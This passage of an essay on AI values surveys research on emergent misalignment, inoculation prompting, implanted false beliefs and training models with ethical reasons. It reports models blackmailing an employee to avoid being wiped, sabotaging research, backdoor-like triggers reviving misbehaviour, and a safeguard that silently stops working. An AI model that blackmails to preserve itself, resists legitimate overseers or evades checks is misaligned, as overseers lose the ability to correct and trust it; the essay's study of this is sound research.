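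Benson-Tilsen also considers a solution in which the agent follows advice from the new understanding only when the consequences have a clear meaning in its old concepts. The hospital machine could accept advice to use a new antibiotic, since everyone agrees that a patient who has recovered from pneumonia is alive, but it would have to ignore advice about the patient on the ventilator. This seems safe, but it prevents the agent from using its new understanding in exactly the cases where the old concepts were inadequate.

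The dilemma is less severe than it sounds, because Benson-Tilsen uses "values" broadly, for almost any way in which part of a mind controls the rest of the mind or the world. In that sense, nearly any learning changes values. People who learned that heat is the motion of particles integrated the discovery completely and still like warm baths. He also says it isn't clear whether new understanding must change an agent's values, and he guesses that human values are somehow compatible with learning. But he is right that an agent can't always integrate new understanding without changing its values, as the two opponents of coercion found.

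*The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, 2023) adds that an agent's conduct can change even if the part that contains its values stays the same. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. A growing mind is in a similar position, and an unchanged part of it may do a different job once the parts around it have changed. Code can likewise behave differently after someone rewrites a function it uses.

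Suppose the hospital machine has the rule "Ask a doctor whenever you are unsure whether a patient is alive." As the machine learns a great deal of biology, it becomes more confident in its own judgements, so it asks ten times a day at first, then once a month, and finally never. The rule itself hasn't changed, so anyone who inspected the machine's rules would find the safeguard still in place.

Tsvibt accepts that people can sometimes predict where a mind will end up without understanding how it gets there. A spectator who can't foresee Garry Kasparov's moves can still be fairly sure he will win. The spectator can predict this because the rules of chess define winning, and nothing Kasparov discovers during a game can change them. The hospital machine's designers have no similarly fixed definition of keeping patients alive.

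### Arguing oneself out of a value

An agent that is given reasons for its values may find a flaw in those reasons, or somebody may persuade it that there is one. The doctor gave up trying to convert her patients because she saw that her reason was bad, and most people would call that an improvement. But if an agent can drop any value whose reasons no longer convince it, its designers can't rely on any of its values.

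Askell and Carlsmith list seven "hard constraints" that the model should keep whatever arguments it hears. One is never to give serious help to anyone who wants to make weapons capable of mass casualties. The model may admit that it can't answer an argument for breaking a constraint, but it should still refuse, and a persuasive argument should make it more suspicious.

There is a good statistical case for not crossing a line even when the argument for crossing it is convincing, though this may sound like a refusal to think. Suppose a model faces a million situations in which someone might argue for crossing a line, and crossing it would be right in 10 of them. If the model found the argument convincing in all 10 and in 1 per cent of the rest, it would be convinced about 10,010 times. If it crossed the line each time, it would be wrong in about 999 of every 1,000 crossings.

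Keeping the limits fixed means accepting the 10 mistakes. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that the constraints may sometimes feel wrong, or be wrong, and compare abiding by them anyway to keeping a promise after circumstances have changed. The doctor does much the same when she pays the girl's school fees although she no longer believes in the God she swore by.

The same firmness would protect a bad value just as well. If the father who forbade his daughter to marry an outsider had treated every good argument against the ban as a sign of manipulation, he could never have learned that he was wrong. So designers should probably fix only values where a mistake in one direction would be far worse than a mistake in the other. The seven constraints all forbid actions, and none requires the model to prevent what other people do, so refusing to help with a weapon can never break one of them. "Never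 let a patient die" is a much worse candidate, because the hospital machine could break it by acting or by doing nothing.

An agent with fixed values can still argue about the concepts in them. A machine that would never accept an argument for killing a patient might accept an argument that the patient is already dead. The Harvard committee made that argument about patients on ventilators and may well have been right. An agent that wanted organs could make the same argument about patients who might have woken up. Askell and Carlsmith apply the hard constraints only to flagrant cases, where the model knows or thinks it quite likely that an action would violate one. They leave unclear cases to the model's judgement, so a model that had convinced itself of a narrower concept of "killing" would see fewer cases as flagrant.

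The value of accepting correction has a similar weak point. If somebody steals a copy of the model, or a group inside Anthropic bypasses the company's official processes, Askell and Carlsmith don't want the model to help them control it. This exception seems necessary, since otherwise the model would have to obey thieves. But it also means a model could keep the value exactly as written and still resist its legitimate overseers, if it became convinced they were impostors.

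## Whether the reasons given to language models change what they learn

Anthropic explains Claude's values to Claude, hoping it will apply them sensibly in cases nobody listed. Researchers can test part of this hope by training two copies of a language model on the same behaviour, including a reason for the behaviour in only one copy's training data, and comparing how the copies act in new situations.

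Models, like people, may state reasons that have little to do with what drives their behaviour. Most of these experiments measure what models do without asking why, so they are evidence about the causes of behaviour. A few mainly measure what models write about themselves.

### Insecure code for a class

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained,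 Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers was 20 per cent on eight questions the team had picked because they showed interesting behaviour, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Betley's team also fine-tuned models on two control datasets. One contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on computer security. Neither dataset made the models broadly harmful. The team reasoned that an assistant who plants a security hole without being asked is probably malicious, while one who writes it for a teacher need not be.

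In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison with GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model. They fine-tuned it seven times on the insecure code with a stated purpose and seven times on secure code, then collected 100 answers to each of eight questions. On ordinary questions, both groups of models gave almost no misaligned answers, as in the original study. The researchers then added wording that resembled the training data, such as "I'm preparing materials for my class". The models trained on secure code still behaved well, but 7.1 per cent of answers from the models trained on insecure code were misaligned. When asked about gender roles, one model replied that women belong in the kitchen. For GPT-4o, the rate of misaligned answers was only 0.3 per cent.

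The original result therefore also held in the newer model. The insecure code was the same with and without the stated purpose, so the purpose did change what the models learned. But some of the harmful behavior remained in GPT-4.1, and a classroom setting brought it out.

Emergent misalignment is also less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models from four families, training each one twice. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both runs. Most of the others showed little or no broad harm that a classroom purpose could have prevented. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid the misalignment by stopping training early, and the model still kept at least 90 per cent of its new skill at writing insecure code. They used secure code as the control, so they didn't test whether a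 stated purpose would have protected the two large models.

### Requesting the bad behaviour

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, developed a general method much like the classroom request. They add a sentence calling for the unwanted behaviour to each training example, and remove it after training. In one test they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the resulting model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

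They then paired the insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models still wrote insecure code afterwards, but emergent misalignment almost disappeared. A longer prompt saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors also worked. A placebo with very similar wording that mentioned code but no errors did not, so the prompt had to describe the behaviour.

Tan and colleagues think that the sentence works by making the examples less surprising. Fine-tuning changes a model more when the model had assigned the example a low probability. Suppose it would normally answer an English question in Spanish once in 1,000 times. A Spanish answer then carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of surprise, and training reduces this by making the model more likely to answer in Spanish everywhere. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 90 per cent,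 the surprise is only 0.15 bits, so training changes the model little.

In another experiment, the researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, that it speaks German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers. When these answers came with the usual prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", the model began to speak German as Bob too. When they came with "You are Alice", it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, "You are Alice" did not stop the German from spreading. The prompt could explain the German only if the model had already learned something about Alice. In a similar test with capital letters, however, the prompt had a much weaker effect.

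Sometimes the sentence given to a model doesn't seem to work as a reason. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of random numbers. A fresh copy fine-tuned on the numbers named the owl as its favourite animal 25 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent. A prompt about loving owls prevented this increase, and so did one about hating owls, but one about loving birds did not. Hating owls would be a poor explanation for preferring them, so the word "owl" probably mattered more than what the prompt said about owls.

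Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on small, older models, including Qwen 2 7B and Gemma 2B, usually with at least five training runs per condition. In one setting, every training solution passed the visible test without solving the problem. Asking for such cheating during training made the model cheat less afterwards. In four of five comparisons, prompts that had drawn out more of the bad behaviour before training also gave more protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90, which fits the idea about surprise. The fifth comparison fits less well, because the prompts helped even though none of them had made the original Qwen model cheat. The method was also sensitive to wording. In a test of flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

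### What brings the behaviour back

The method would be more reassuring if the model had learned that the bad behaviour was acceptable only on request. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with eight GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code and the "malicious, evil" prompt. The models behaved well without instructions, but harmless instructions such as "You are a truthful assistant" brought back some of the misalignment. The same instructions did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in models trained on secure code.

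In another experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The model then gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question had the same format as those 90. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training data suppressed this behaviour in nine of ten runs, but in those nine models, including the same sentence in the prompt brought it back almost every time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought it back too, which should not have happened if the first sentence had worked as permission.

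Later work supports this. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the method at an earlier stage of training, with an invented word in the prompt. Negating the prompt often still brings out the misaligned behaviour, although the strength of the effect varies a lot between runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts are best at bringing the behaviour back when they put the model into an internal state close to the one the original prompt produced. This similarity predicts the behaviour's return better than similarity between the prompts' texts does.

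The meaning of the sentence therefore seems to matter most during training, when it has to make the behaviour expected. Afterwards, anything that resembles the training situation closely enough may trigger the behaviour again, even if it says the opposite. The doctor's reasons for healing don't work like this, since she wouldn't give a patient morphine after being told that he was *not* suffering.

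Changing how the training data is produced can weaken the cue. When GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions from another model's responses, 21.6 per cent of its later answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the original prompt. When it learned from its own responses, the figure was 11.6 per cent, and harmless or opposite prompts no longer had any effect. Dubiński and colleagues also found less misalignment when the training data included the reasoning that led to each answer. Neither change eliminated misalignment, and training Qwen3-32B on its own responses made little difference.

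### Beliefs implanted from invented documents

Researchers can also change a model's belief and observe how it then behaves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, written as if it were true, then fine-tuned the model on them.

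The model's behaviour changed along with its answers. When asked for a program to control a smart oven, it used the false temperature, and the false claim also affected its estimates of what bakeries spend on maintenance. The belief was also fairly robust. It survived four rounds of argument with another model, and telling the model that it had just been trained on something false made only a small difference. Letting Qwen3-32B, a newer model that reasons before answering, think for longer also had little effect on six implanted beliefs.

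Less plausible claims were harder to implant firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law in physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of disbelief in the internal activity of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A simple classifier could distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible falsehoods. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the less plausible ones, because the classifier may have detected peculiarities of the invented documents instead.

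Stating the claim in the model's instructions also changed its behaviour, but the belief collapsed when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the strengths of instructions and training. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each claim stated before its document, and then gave it new claims in its instructions. They counted the model as believing a claim if it acted on the claim without citing its instructions as the source. On simple questions, it met this test 9 per cent of the time before training and 86 per cent after training on 10,000 claims. Two other small models showed similar trends. When challenged, these beliefs still gave way more often than beliefs implanted one at a time.

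The trained model sometimes revealed that it was relying on a source by writing that "the provided facts" supported its answer, so Sutradhar and Roger rewarded it for acting on the claim without mentioning the source. This changed the justification it stated, but a model can learn to leave out a source and still depend on it. They acknowledge that training a model on their own measure makes the measure harder to trust. As a further check, they translated the model's internal activity into words and found few words such as "false" or "mistaken".

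None of this amounts to a change of worldview. Slocum and colleagues note that they tested isolated facts, not moral beliefs or connected systems of beliefs.

An experiment by James Chua and colleagues comes a little closer, since it changed what models said about their own nature. In *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), they fine-tuned models on text containing claims to be conscious. The models then expressed preferences that the text did not mention, including sadness about being shut down and a wish for lasting memory and more autonomy. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The models remained cooperative on practical tasks, so this is mainly evidence about the values they state.

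### Explanations compared with examples

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, is the most direct comparison of training with and without reasons. It mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that sometimes did harmful things in invented scenarios. In one scenario, the model learned from emails that an employee who was about to wipe it was having an affair, and it could try to blackmail him. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

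The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option. In their second dataset, the assistant also didn't take that option, but it more often discussed the ethics of the choice. In a third, the assistant faced no dilemma itself but advised users who did.

| Further training | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
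| Good actions, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good actions with ethical reasons, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Good actions with ethical reasons, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Reasoned advice to users, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

In the final rewrite, Claude revised each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution as closely as possible. The result for advice is the most striking in the table because the model was trained only on conversations in which somebody else had to act. In a broader test of misaligned behaviour, it also did better than the models trained on dilemmas.

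This is good evidence that training on explanations can improve what a model does, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons. To get more ethical reasoning, the researchers had instructed the model to be open, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people. The responses may have shown better conduct as well as better reasons, for instance by reporting a problem instead of ignoring it. A stricter test would attach irrelevant or bad reasons to the same actions, much as Tan and colleagues used a placebo.

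The researchers had switched off the reasoning the model normally does before answering, so the reasons in the training data were also explanations addressed to a reader. The model learned to state better reasons and to act better at the same time. It may act better because of those reasons, or the explanations may have taught it to play a more ethical character, which produces both the better reasons and the better actions.

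Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behaved admirably. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. But the trained models gave different answers when asked "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference. A model can describe the values of the character it is supposed to be and report different ones as its own.

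Anthropic has used these methods for every Claude model since Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.5 took none of the harmful actions in these scenarios. That is encouraging, but much else in its training had changed too. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how well the methods work as models become more capable.

OpenAI got a much weaker result from a related method. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) had reported that adding more text about well-behaved AI systems to a model's early training made it better behaved, and that the benefit lasted. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) repeated part of this with a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose well, another on the same number about systems that chose badly, and a third on neither. The documents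 also explained why each system had rejected the alternative.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. In ordinary conversations, the first two mostly behaved alike, and in tasks where the models acted on their own, all three had about the same average score. On one test, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour behaved better than the copy trained on documents about good behaviour.

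This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. The documents in OpenAI's experiment described fictional systems, not the model's own character, and the researchers left out the usual safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect. They also changed the behaviour together with the reasons, so they can't tell how much the reasons contributed. But the experiment shows that reading about good choices and the reasons for them isn't always enough.

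Rewarding good behaviour, like giving explanations, can improve behaviour outside the training cases. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Scores improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training hadn't covered, and the improvements held up when people tried to undermine them.

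Someone who writes down a value and its reasons will also find it hard to predict what else a model will learn from them. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained copies of four open models (Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, in two sizes each) on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value per copy, and measured how this affected the other values. The similarity of two values' descriptions barely predicted how much training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. Comparing the models' internal activity as they applied each value gave a correlation of 0.45, where a perfect method of this kind could have reached about 0.89.

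### Stated reasons and moral choices

Other studies examine the moral reasons that already trained models give. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) covers 13 models and grades their reasons by stage of moral development. Some models justified their choices with high-stage reasons but chose actions typical of a low stage. Those models' stated reasons are a poor guide to what they choose.

Models' verdicts can also depend on things nobody would offer as a reason, such as who tells the story. Van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 129,156 judgements of everyday disputes from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 37.9 per cent of the disputes, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes to the text but flipped when somebody else told the story. Those two models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

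The doctor stopped trying to convert her patients when she lost her reason for doing so. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model does the same, by refuting the particular reason it gave for a verdict and then checking whether the verdict changed. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close. It presents a model with a persuasive argument after its first judgement, then checks whether the model's verdict and ethical framework have changed.

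Researchers can still separate two possible reasons by finding cases where the two would lead to different actions. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) does this for models that hold back from breaking rules. In most scenarios, following the rule also does less harm, so a model might be respecting the rule or protecting people. The study uses 264 scenarios in which following an approval rule would let a stranger suffer a loss. The model could prevent the loss only by openly breaking the rule, and would gain nothing by doing so. The models' restraint depended on the rule rather than the amount of harm. If one of them had explained its restraint in ordinary cases as concern for people, that explanation would have been wrong, or at least incomplete.
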